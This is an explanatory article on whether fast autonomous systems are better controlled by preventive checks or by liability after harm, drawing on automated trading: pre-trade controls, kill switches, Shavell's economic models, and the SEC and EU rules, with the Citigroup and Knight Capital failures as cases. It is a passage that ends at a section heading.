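# Prevention before the act or liability after it: controlling fast autonomous systems, with evidence from automated trading

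## How automated trading works and where control can act

Automated trading, or algorithmic trading, is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by computer programs that set the terms of their own orders. European Union law defines it broadly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can count as algorithmic when a computer determines any aspect of an order, unless the program only routes the order to a trading venue or processes the trade afterwards.

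Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) write in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that people on trading floors and at dealing desks still handled the large majority of transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, whereas most major markets are now almost entirely electronic. This change lowered trading costs, but it also introduced systems that can complete a great many wrong trades before a supervisor has read the first warning.

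Regulators require safeguards before a program may trade, and they cancel trades and punish firms after something has gone wrong. How much of each is enough remains unsettled, even in detail. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, issued guidance on algorithmic trading that concentrated on areas where national supervisors' practices had diverged, including the checks on orders and the testing of programs (ESMA, 2026). The guidance also touches on artificial intelligence, which trading firms now use extensively. The same choice between prevention and later correction arises for AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out sequences of actions towards a goal with limited human approval.

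### The path of an order

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. The basic form is the limit order, which specifies a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and the worst price the sender will accept. A market order sets no price limit and trades at the best price available. Suppose a fund's program sends a limit order to buy 400 shares of a company at no more than £10.02 each.

The order goes first to a broker, a firm that carries customers' orders to the market. FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, describes the steps for an ordinary investor's order. The broker reviews the order against its legal obligations and its own policies. It then executes the order itself or sends it to an exchange, to a trading venue that is not an exchange, or to a wholesale dealer that may trade from its own inventory.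 Computers usually do all of this. The broker's review is therefore the first point at which an outside firm can stop a bad order, before it reaches any market.

An exchange publishes current prices and matches buyers with sellers. In the modern exchange that Aquilina and colleagues describe, a message crosses a firewall and reaches a gateway, which verifies it, runs risk checks and translates it into the exchange's internal language. Many gateways work in parallel, so a component called the sequencer merges their output into one queue for each security. The queue leads to the matching engine, which must handle messages one at a time, so engineers move as much work as they can to the other components.

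The matching engine maintains the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade. A waiting order to buy is a bid, and a waiting order to sell is an offer (or ask). Suppose the book has a best bid of £9.99 and offers of 300 shares at £10.01 and 500 at £10.02. The fund's order trades with the cheapest offer first, taking 300 shares at £10.01 and then 100 at £10.02. If two offers have the same price, the older one trades first. If the fund had wanted more shares than were available within its limit, the remainder would have stayed in the book as a new bid.

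A market order for 5,000 shares would have got a worse price, because it would have used up both offers and then been filled at the next prices above them, at £10.10 or £11 or higher. How far the price rose would depend on the market's liquidity, the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity consists largely of other people's waiting orders, which they can withdraw at any moment.

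Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell. A market maker buys from customers at its bid price and sells to them at a higher one, as the finance professor James Angel describes it in a US Congressional Research Service note (2021). The margin is thin, and a market maker whose prices are out of date loses money to whoever trades on them first, so speed matters. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade in large volume at very high speed and hold positions briefly, although the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) reports that the term has no universal or legal definition. Such a firm may both supply quotes to the market and trade against the outdated quotes of others.

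Aquilina and colleagues measured these contests using about 2.2 billion messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, covering about 350 large British companies. The messages include failed attempts, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could see who had lost each race and by how much. They counted 537 races a day, about one a minute, for the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British shares. In the typical race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

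Some of the losing firms were trying to cancel their orders. A firm whose cancellation arrives a few microseconds late receives an error message because its order has already traded. Likewise, any emergency control that works by cancelling orders can stop only orders that have not yet traded.

A matched trade still has to settle, which means that the securities are officially transferred to the buyer and the cash to the seller. According to DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, the market's systems in the United States report the trade to a clearing house, which steps in between the two sides and takes responsibility for completing it. The clearing house works out the net amount each firm owes, then a depository moves the securities and the firms' banks move the money. Settlement in the United States has taken one business day as standard since 28 May 2024, according to *New "T+1" Settlement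 Cycle*, a staff bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator. Britain still takes two days, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is preparing firms for a move to one day in October 2027. The EU will switch on 11 October 2027, according to the FCA's *About T+1 settlement*. Until settlement, neither the securities nor the cash has changed hands, and a mistaken trade is easier to undo than it is afterwards.

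### From microseconds to years

A person cannot take part in a race that lasts ten microseconds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a 2012 paper on sudden price jumps, reports that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. That is enough time for 65,000 such races in a row. The paper also gives examples of price jumps that began and ended within 25 milliseconds.

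The paper traces such events to the collective behaviour of many trading programs. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) question that explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. In at least 60 percent of the events they studied, a single market order accounted for the largest part of the price change. The disagreement matters for control because a check on individual orders can catch one that is too large for the market, but may pass every order in a chain reaction among several firms. Under either explanation, the price has moved before a person could have reacted.

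Supervision of a trading program is slower than human perception. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm, allows a firm's monitoring system up to five seconds to raise an alert. A staff member must then work out what the alert means and what to do about it.

Human correction can take far longer. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the London-based arm of the American bank, meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion through a typing error. The firm's monitoring teams did not warn the trader, who found the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. By then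 the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Its controls had blocked part of the order, and the program that received the rest sold it in portions meant to last the whole day, according to the FCA. If the program had sold everything at once, the trader might have had very little left to cancel.

The penalties came in May 2024, two years after the error. Citigroup had agreed to settle, which earned it a 30 percent discount. A contested case, with a trial and appeals, can take much longer.

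### Before, during and after the act

*In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) draws the usual legal distinction between ex ante regulation, which takes effect before the conduct in question, and ex post regulation, which takes effect after it. "Before the conduct" is ambiguous for a program that sends orders all day, because there is always another order to come. More exactly, an ex ante control is a rule or device that must be in place before a system acts, whether it blocks, limits or stops the action. An ex post control is a response after the harm, such as a cancelled trade, damages, a fine or a prosecution.

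By this definition, a kill switch is an ex ante control, even though it is used during a failure. The EU regulation requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue where it trades. Engineers have to build that function in advance, since a firm cannot improvise it while a program is malfunctioning. A circuit breaker is also an ex ante control, because the exchange sets the threshold before a price movement triggers the pause.

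Despite their name, the regulation's "post-trade controls" can prevent later trades as well as respond to earlier ones. Firms must operate them continuously, and when one triggers, the response may include shutting down the algorithm.

Penalties imposed after the event can also enforce rules that require preventive controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup after a trader's typing error, finding that the firm had lacked effective systems to prevent erroneous orders. It dated the breaches from 1 April 2018, so the firm had been breaking the rules for four years when the trader made the mistake. Without the prospect of such fines, compliance would depend on firms' goodwill.

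Insurance also combines prevention and liability. A court orders damages only after harm, but the same reply to Galle explains how liability insurance turns that liability into a form of ex ante regulation. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to set conditions or charge more beforehand.

The five main controls fall in this order:

| Control | When it acts | What it does | Kind |
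|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | Before the order reaches the market | An automatic check rejects an order that breaks a set limit, for instance on size or price. | Ex ante |
| Kill switch | During a failure, once a person or a program has detected it | It cancels the open orders of one system or firm and stops it from sending more. | Ex ante |
| Circuit breaker | During a sharp price move | It pauses or limits trading in a security or a whole market, for everyone. | Ex ante |
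| Trade cancellation | After the trade | The exchange cancels or adjusts a trade whose price was far from the market. | Ex post |
| Liability | Often years after the trade | Courts and regulators make those responsible pay damages or fines, or prosecute them. | Ex post |

The economic cases for prevention and for liability depend largely on who knows about the danger beforehand and who can pay for the harm afterwards. Few regulators rely on only one of them. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl recommend combining the two for trading systems that use machine learning.

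### Trading as a source of evidence

Automated trading offers unusually good evidence on how these controls perform, partly because its records are so exact. In the London data that Aquilina and colleagues used, a single hardware clock stamped every message to the nearest tenth of a microsecond, so researchers can order events that are only a few microseconds apart. The European Commission requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order they send to a trading venue. Their surveillance systems must also be able to replay the order data.

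Public authorities then investigate large failures and publish their findings. They reported on the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices fell and largely recovered within minutes, and on a similar episode in US government bonds on 15 October 2014. The notice on Citigroup even records how many warnings fitted on the trader's screen. Outside finance, few operators of autonomous systems have had to account for an error in such detail.

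Exact records do not always reveal a cause. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* cites the official report on the 2014 episode, whose investigators found no clear, single cause of the price movement even though they had data on individual participants. Such records are also hard to obtain. The London researchers got their messages only because the FCA used a legal power to demand them from the exchange, and to their knowledge no earlier study had worked with the full message traffic. Published cases also overrepresent failures, because an order that a check rejects seldom leads to an official report. Outsiders therefore know much more about the controls that failed than about how often the others worked.

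## When prevention beats liability: the economic argument

Economists who compare prevention with liability look for the level of care that minimizes the sum of the harm from accidents and the spending on avoiding them. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose that level without being required to, because it would bear the whole sum itself. The economic case for rules in advance therefore rests on the ways in which liability fails to make firms pay for all the harm they cause.

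*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) names four considerations that decide between liability and regulation. The first is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the decision about care to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm understands the danger better than the authorities do. The second is whether the firm could pay for all the harm, and the third is whether it might never be sued. Liability is weaker if the firm could not pay or might not face a suit. The fourth is administrative cost, which tends to favour liability because lawyers and courts have work to do only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. Each case is expensive, however, and Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more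 to run for every dollar that a victim receives.

Felling a tree in a garden is the standard example of a risk to leave to the courts. No authority could know much about the chance that one particular tree will hit the neighbour's garage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the owner can probably pay. Liability works less well for a dam, whose collapse can do many times more damage than its owner can pay for, or for pollution, which may cause an illness decades later that nobody can trace to its source. Liability suits a trading firm in one respect, because the firm knows its own programs far better than a regulator does. But those programs can lose more than the firm's capital within minutes, leaving it unable to cover the losses.

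### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into mathematics. Each party spends an amount *x* on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, and an accident causes harm *h*. Society wants to minimise

*x + p(x) × h*.

Under liability, the party minimises something smaller:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*.

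Here *q* is the probability that the party is sued after causing harm, *y* is its assets, and *min(h, y)* is the lesser of the harm and the assets. If *q* is below 1, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the party takes too little care. It still takes more care as the harm it could cause increases, but only until that harm equals its assets.

The regulator has a different handicap because it knows only the overall distribution of harm, not how much each party might cause. It must therefore set one standard for everyone, and the best one suits a party of average danger. Under that standard, safer parties spend too much on precaution and more dangerous ones spend too little.

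In Shavell's numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. The results depend on how far limited assets and the chance of escaping suit weaken liability:

| Assets of each party | Chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
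| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When both tools are used, the standard can usually be lower, because liability leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the standard requires. The $70 standard affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm; everyone else already spends more than $70 for fear of being sued. If parties have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. Liability alone is best only if every party is certain to be sued for the harm it causes and can pay in full. The published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), therefore stresses that using both is generally advantageous.

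### The firm that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines the limit on assets more closely. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court finds it owes. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

A hypothetical trading firm runs a program that could cause £500m of harm to others. The firm can pay at most £100m, and victims sue it successfully only half the time. A safeguard costing £2m a year would cut the yearly probability of an accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Society's expected harm would fall by 1.5 percent of £500m, or £7.5m a year, so the safeguard is well worth its price. But the firm's expected liability would fall by only 1.5 percent of half of £100m, or £0.75m a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the firm does not buy it.

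Changing one assumption at a time shows which weakness does the damage:

| What the firm can pay | How often victims sue successfully | Yearly fall in expected liability | Does it buy the £2m safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500m | Always | £7.5m | Yes |
| £500m | Half the time | £3.75m | Yes |
| £100m | Always | £1.5m | No |
| £100m | Half the time | £0.75m | No |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that earlier work failed to distinguish defendants who never come to court from those who cannot pay. The difference matters because courts can offset a low chance of suit by raising damages, but only if the firm can pay them. If victims succeed half the time, doubling the award from £500m to £1 billion restores the full incentive to take care for a firm that can pay £1 billion. For a firm with only £100m, that award is no worse than one of £100m.

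The risk of losing its own money to a failing program gives the firm little additional reason to adopt the safeguard. Even if every accident wiped out the firm's whole £100m, the safeguard would save the firm only £1.5m a year on average.

The figures above assume strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. If a court would regard the safeguard as sufficient care, buying it removes the firm's liability as well as making an accident less likely, and the yearly saving rises from £0.75m to £1m. This is the sharper incentive that Shavell found under negligence, but the saving is still only half of what the safeguard costs.

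Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. Suppose the firm must insure the full £500m, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. The premium is £5m a year without the safeguard and £1.25m with it, so the firm buys the safeguard to save £3.75m a year. But this works only if the insurer can see the safeguard and adjust the premium. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that otherwise the firm saves nothing by being careful and may take even less care than it would uninsured. An insurer can fairly easily verify that a firm has installed a device, but it is harder to observe how well the firm trains and supervises its staff. The scope of liability also determines how far insurers can act as regulators, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out in the case of advanced AI developers.

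Authorities could instead admit only firms with large assets. This would exclude some firms that could cover the expected harm of their activity but not the worst case. A rule requiring the safeguard acts more directly, but a firm that complies still does not pay for the accidents that remain, so it may trade more than it should.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the judgment-proof problem affects how firms behave in practice. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies oil and gas producers in Texas, where a 2001 law required firms to buy private insurance against damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms with better records. *The Limits of Limited Liability*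 (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies a change in the opposite direction, a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Neither study measures how strongly a trading firm would respond.

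### When firms cannot predict the courts

A firm that can pay, and that victims always sue, may still take the wrong amount of care. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, traced this to uncertainty about what a court will demand. In their model, the firm chooses its precautions first and learns the legal standard only if an accident leads to a trial. On average the court gets the standard right. The firm minimises

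*C(x) + A(x) × R(x)*,

where *C(x)* is the cost of precaution, *A(x)* is the expected cost of accidents, and *R(x)* is the probability that the court will find precaution *x* inadequate.

Extra precaution helps the firm by reducing the expected cost of accidents and making it less likely to be held liable if one happens. A firm that is nearly certain of the legal standard can remove most of its liability by going slightly beyond it, so it takes too much care. If the standard could lie almost anywhere, a little extra care hardly changes the chance of liability, so the firm takes too little care.

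The paper used genetic engineering, then a new technology, as its example of great uncertainty and car accidents as its example of little uncertainty. The question of how much testing a careful firm gives a trading algorithm before releasing it is arguably closer to the genetic engineering case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry. It accepts tort liability for many ordinary harms from AI but finds it weak for governing the development of the most advanced models. Under the negligence proposals it discusses, judges and juries would define how careful a developer should have been to stop customers from misusing its product.

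A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall in care. The firm knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so it raises its estimate of the legal standard. Because this leads the firm to do more than the minimum requires, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the best minimum is below the socially best level of care. In this sense, the standard and liability are complements. If firms already take too much care, however, adding a minimum makes matters worse. The model assumes that the regulator's standard is perfectly clear and perfectly enforced, which makes regulation look more effective than it is in practice.

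### Adding speed

These models treat an accident as a single event. A runaway program keeps causing harm until something stops it, so its cost depends on time:

*loss before a stop = loss rate × (detection time + decision time + shutdown time)*.

If a program loses £2m a minute and people take 20 minutes to stop it, the loss is £40m. An automatic stop that takes five seconds in total limits the loss to about £0.17m. Both the rate and the delay are plausible. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of faulty trading in 2012, and the Citigroup trader took about 15 minutes to cancel the mistaken order.

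Faster alerts alone prevent only part of the loss. Suppose that people take five of the 20 minutes to notice the problem, twelve to decide what to do, and three to shut the program down. An alert within five seconds, as EU rules require, still leaves a loss of about £30m. Most of the saving comes from deciding beforehand when the program must stop.

Liability cannot make people react faster. At most, it can give a firm a reason to build an automatic stop in advance, and that reason is too weak if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. Delay can also make a firm judgment-proof. If a failure loses £2m a minute, a firm with £30m of capital can cover the first 15 minutes, and further losses fall on its creditors and trading partners.

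An automatic stop will sometimes halt a program that is working properly. Ten needless stops a year at £50,000 each cost £500,000. The stop saves about £39.8m whenever a real failure occurs, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of such a failure is above about 1.3 percent. At 5 percent, the expected saving is about £2m a year. At 1 percent, it is about £0.4m, which is less than the needless stops cost.

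This calculation includes everyone's losses. If other people would bear four-fifths of the damage, even at 5 percent the stop saves the firm only about £0.4m a year. The firm has reason to switch it off, or to set it so loosely that it seldom triggers, although society would want it to stay on. The judgment-proof problem can therefore lead a firm to weaken a control it has already installed.

These calculations assume a steady loss rate, but losses may accelerate as other programs react. They also assume that the automatic stop always works and that stopping ends the harm. However, a halted firm still holds whatever it has bought, and its absence may reduce the liquidity others rely on. The calculations also omit the cost of building and maintaining the stop, which would have to be subtracted from its benefits.

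Part of a trading loss is a transfer. When a program sells too cheaply, the buyer gains what the seller loses, so a firm's £40m loss is not a £40m loss to society. The wider damage comes from misleading prices, failed firms and investors who trade less afterwards, and it may be smaller or much larger than the firm's loss. A firm may also be more careful than its expected liability suggests, because its managers fear dismissal or prison and it wants to protect its reputation. Probabilities such as 2 percent or 0.5 percent are the least reliable figures, because a firm may run for years without a serious failure and learn little about the true rate.

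### Five questions for a fast system

Without reliable figures, the same reasoning still indicates what to ask about any system that acts faster than people can supervise it.

1. Can harm outrun human reaction? Multiply the loss rate by the time that people realistically need to notice, decide and act. If the result is intolerable, the stop must be automatic.
2. Can anyone undo the harm? If an exchange can cancel a bad trade cheaply, a slow response costs less. Once the harm is irreversible, only compensation remains.
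3. Can victims or the authorities find the responsible party? This is *q* in Shavell's model. Good records raise it, and harm that several systems cause together lowers it.
4. Can that party pay? The relevant comparison is between its assets and insurance and the worst harm that it could plausibly cause before a stop, not the average loss.
5. Can a rule-maker specify a safe limit in advance? If not, a mandatory control may block useful activity without preventing much harm.

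The case for prevention is strongest when harm is fast and irreversible, the responsible party is hard to find or unable to pay, and a workable limit exists. Real systems will often meet only some of these conditions. If harm is fast and ruinous but nobody can specify a safe limit, a rule-maker may have to restrict the scale of the activity or require firms to hold a minimum level of assets before taking part. Administrative cost is not a separate consideration because a program, once built, can check orders cheaply. The main continuing burden is then needless stops, which are already counted.

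A firm that can be identified and can pay for the harm it causes may still not take enough care. Citigroup was easy to identify and could pay its fines, yet its controls had been deficient for years. Shavell allows for such cases, noting that firms may be unable to control their employees perfectly. The legal scholar Yesha Yadav goes further and argues that the usual forms of liability are poorly suited to automated markets.

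### Do rule-makers know enough?

Firms understand their own programs better than any regulator, so critics of prevention expect official limits to be too tight for some firms, too loose for others, and out of date for all of them. Shavell's model already accounts for most of this objection. Its regulator cannot tell one party from another, yet regulation still beats liability when parties have few enough assets or are sued rarely enough, because they then have little to lose by causing harm.

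Courts need information too. Under strict liability, a court has to establish only the harm and who caused it. The harm has already happened by then, which gives strict liability an advantage over any rule that depends on predicting harm. A court applying negligence must also decide how much care would have been right. The regulator faces much the same problem, though the court has the evidence of one accident to help.

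The firm does not always know more than the regulator. Shavell extended the model to a danger with two parts, one known only to the party and the other only to the regulator. If the regulator's part is larger than parties believe, they take too little care even when they could pay for all the harm. In the numerical version, the best standard alongside liability is $81 when the part of the harm hidden from parties is $20,000, $70 when it is $10,000, and zero when there is no hidden part. Similarly, a trading firm knows its own strategy but cannot see how many other firms would sell at the same moment, whereas an exchange or a regulator with everyone's orders might.

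A limit can also be useful without being precise. The Citigroup trader's order was more than 7,000 times the intended size, and a regulator could have chosen a limit between the two figures without understanding the bank's strategy. Shavell's work and that of Kolstad and colleagues both support modest minimum standards, with liability giving firms a reason to do more. A rule can also require firms to set their own limits. This uses their knowledge but brings back the incentive problem, because a firm that would bear little of the loss may choose a high limit.

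The objection to advance rules is strongest when the harm is new. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance rules for AI cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once systems are in use, and it calls for more attention to what happens afterwards. Kolstad and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that liability is a poor guide for new harms because courts' standards are least predictable in those cases. Their model cannot settle the matter because it assumes the regulator makes no mistakes.

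How much a regulator needs to know depends on the kind of rule. A regulator would have to foresee how a program could fail in order to prescribe its behavior in every situation. Capping the size of its orders, or stopping it at a given loss, only requires a judgment about how much damage is tolerable, whatever the cause. Such limits can still be badly set, and they do not prevent harm that no one is measuring.

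## Checks before an order reaches the market

A pre-trade control rejects any order that breaks a limit the firm set beforehand. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the American rule on such checks, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at about $20. If people take two minutes to detect the fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A computer can reject the faulty orders as they arrive, provided that they break a limit it has been given.

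### Through the gate, check by check

Suppose a fund's program sends an order to buy 5,000 shares at £10.02 when the market price is £10. The order is worth about £50,000. Most firms would put it through five kinds of check.

A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from the market price. If the market price is £10 and the collar is 5 percent, the fund can bid up to £10.50, so its order passes, but a bid of £100.20 caused by a misplaced decimal point would be rejected. The SEC gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A collar doesn't catch errors in orders priced close to the market. If a malfunctioning program keeps buying at the market price, every order passes, and because its purchases push the price up, the collar moves up too. The EU regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* therefore requires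 collars that apply over a period of time as well as to each order.

Limits on the number of shares and the total value of an order catch orders that are too big. Firms need both, because a small number of expensive shares can be worth more than millions of cheap ones. Some firms also compare an order with the stock's average daily volume, since a £1 million order that is trivial in a large company's shares may overwhelm the market in a small company's. All these limits miss a large mistaken order that a program has already split into small ones. If a program splits a mistaken £50 million purchase into 1,000 orders of £50,000, each one looks ordinary. A firm therefore has to check the original instruction as well as the smaller orders.

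A duplicate check looks for repeats of the same order. Brokers told the SEC that they would struggle to set it, because customers sometimes repeat an order on purpose, and the SEC let them take each customer's habits into account. At Citigroup in May 2021, one client's order led the bank's systems to generate about 600 orders a second, and staff stopped them only after 1,066,493. The bank had a duplicate check, but in January it had switched off a control that another of its systems already performed, and a software bug disabled the duplicate check too, along with checks on volume and price, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The exchange noticed the problem, but the bank's monitoring teams received no alert, because the disabled duplicate check would have triggered it.

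A message limit counts messages whatever they contain, so it can stop a flood of orders even if the duplicate check fails or the orders differ slightly. It would not stop a single enormous order. It is also hard to set for market makers, who revise their quotes in many securities whenever prices move. The EU limit counts cancellations as well as new orders, so a low limit could prevent a market maker from withdrawing outdated quotes when it most needs to.

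A broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and rejects any order that would take the total exposure over the relevant threshold. This check can catch 1,000 orders of £50,000 even if each is acceptable on its own. The SEC wants brokers to count orders on entry, before they trade, because a fast program can build up a ruinous exposure in the meantime. Since some programs cancel most of their orders, brokers may apply a discount for orders that are unlikely to trade. A market maker with £40 million of open quotes, of which 5 percent usually trade, might use up only £2 million of its threshold. The discount is least reliable in a crash, when exposure matters most, because far more of the market maker's bids could trade at once. Thresholds also protect the broker better than they protect the market, because a wealthy customer can do a lot of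 damage without reaching its limit.

### What the checks cost

A firm whose checks add even a few microseconds will lose some races of the kind Aquilina and colleagues measured. The SEC accepted that its rule would slow trading, reduce liquidity and raise costs, and that it might restrict some smaller trading firms.

The same competition made voluntary checks hard to sustain. The SEC cited an estimate that 38 percent of daily US share volume came through "naked" access, in which customers traded under a broker's identity without any pre-trade check. Some brokers refused to offer this because it was dangerous, and the SEC feared that competition would eventually force them to. A rule that binds everyone removes most of that pressure, although a firm with faster checks still has an edge.

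The SEC and some respondents disagreed about how much the systems themselves would cost. The SEC estimated an average of $51,000 per broker to build or upgrade them and $47,300 a year to maintain them. One respondent put the cost of systems bought from vendors at more than $1 million a year, and another at more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had most of what they needed.

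Checks also reject good orders. A broker may enforce a customer's $1 million credit threshold by allowing $200,000 on each of five exchanges, which means assuming the customer has used the full amount on the other four. The broker will then reject a $300,000 order on one exchange even if the customer has no other orders open.

A rejection can itself cause harm if staff handle it badly. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client asked Citigroup in May 2018 to transfer a holding of 3.5 million shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number at the day's closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected them. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale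 only after the auction. Without the sale to offset it, the purchase drove up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit had worked, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders, so staff resubmitted one without dealing with the other.

### The American rule: the broker must hold the controls

SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, dates from November 2010. Among the accidents behind it was one on 30 September 2008, when mistaken orders from a single participant sent Google's shares down by 93 percent at one point. The rule covers every broker with direct access to an exchange or similar venue, whether it trades for itself or for customers. The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that:

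- exceed a credit or capital threshold;
- fall outside limits on price or size, singly or over a short period;
- appear to be duplicates;
- involve securities that the broker or customer may not trade; or
- break a rule that applies before entry, such as a halt in trading.

The broker must also keep unauthorised people out of its trading systems and give its surveillance staff immediate reports of trades. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that the rule applies to market makers' quotes. Manual checks are enough only if the order is executed without any electronic system.

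These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own checks. The SEC objected that this left customers to police themselves, while the broker bore the immediate financial risk and was responsible for every trade made under its identity. Shavell's argument about limited assets supports the SEC, because a customer that could leave its broker with the losses has a reason to prefer loose limits.

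Only the broker's own staff may decide to change a setting, such as a customer's credit limit, during the day. The broker may use software from an outside supplier or an exchange, but not from the customer or the customer's affiliates, and it must verify that the software works. Customers may add stricter checks of their own. Under the SEC's one exception, a broker may assign certain regulatory duties, such as surveillance for manipulation, by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. The assigning broker must still control the financial limits itself and stays responsible for the result.

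Several respondents wanted exchanges to run the checks so that every order would face the same ones, but the SEC kept the duty on brokers. One practical reason to keep it there is that an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, so it cannot enforce a limit on a customer's total across all markets. Exchanges can still add their own checks. In Britain, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run price collars and limits on order value and volume.

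Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. Brokers complained about the burden, and some proposed that a chief risk officer or an outside firm certify instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive, but expected the task to take them about five hours a year, with specialists doing most of the work. The certificate is based on periodic testing of the controls, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. Its reliability therefore depends on that testing. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's program ran out of control in August 2012.

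### The European rule: test the program as well

The EU's counterpart is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It lists the checks by name: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits. It also requires a cap on how many times a strategy can run before a member of staff has to re-enable it. Like the American rule, it lets each firm set the figures.

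RTS 6 goes further than the Market Access Rule in regulating how firms build and release their programs. According to the European Commission's text, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before deploying it or changing it substantially, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. Before deployment, the firm must also limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it holds and the venues it uses.

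Firms must repeat part of this work every year. They run their systems at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months, and they write a validation report that senior management must approve. The volume test shows whether the systems can handle the load, but it provides little evidence about whether any check would catch an order thousands of times too large.

Alerts are meant to catch problems that the pre-trade limits miss. A firm must monitor its trading for signs of disorder and for breaches of those limits. The five-second deadline applies only to the computer generating the alert, while the person who receives it should act "as soon as possible", taking into account a reasonable level of efficiency and expense.

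The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At some firms, however, responsibility for the controls was unclear, compliance staff barely understood them, or simulated tests covered too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, so its findings are stronger evidence that the controls existed than that they would work in a crisis. It required two of the firms to attest formally to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). In the EU, ESMA's 2026 guidance addressed differences between national supervisors that remained eight years after RTS 6 took effect.

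### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

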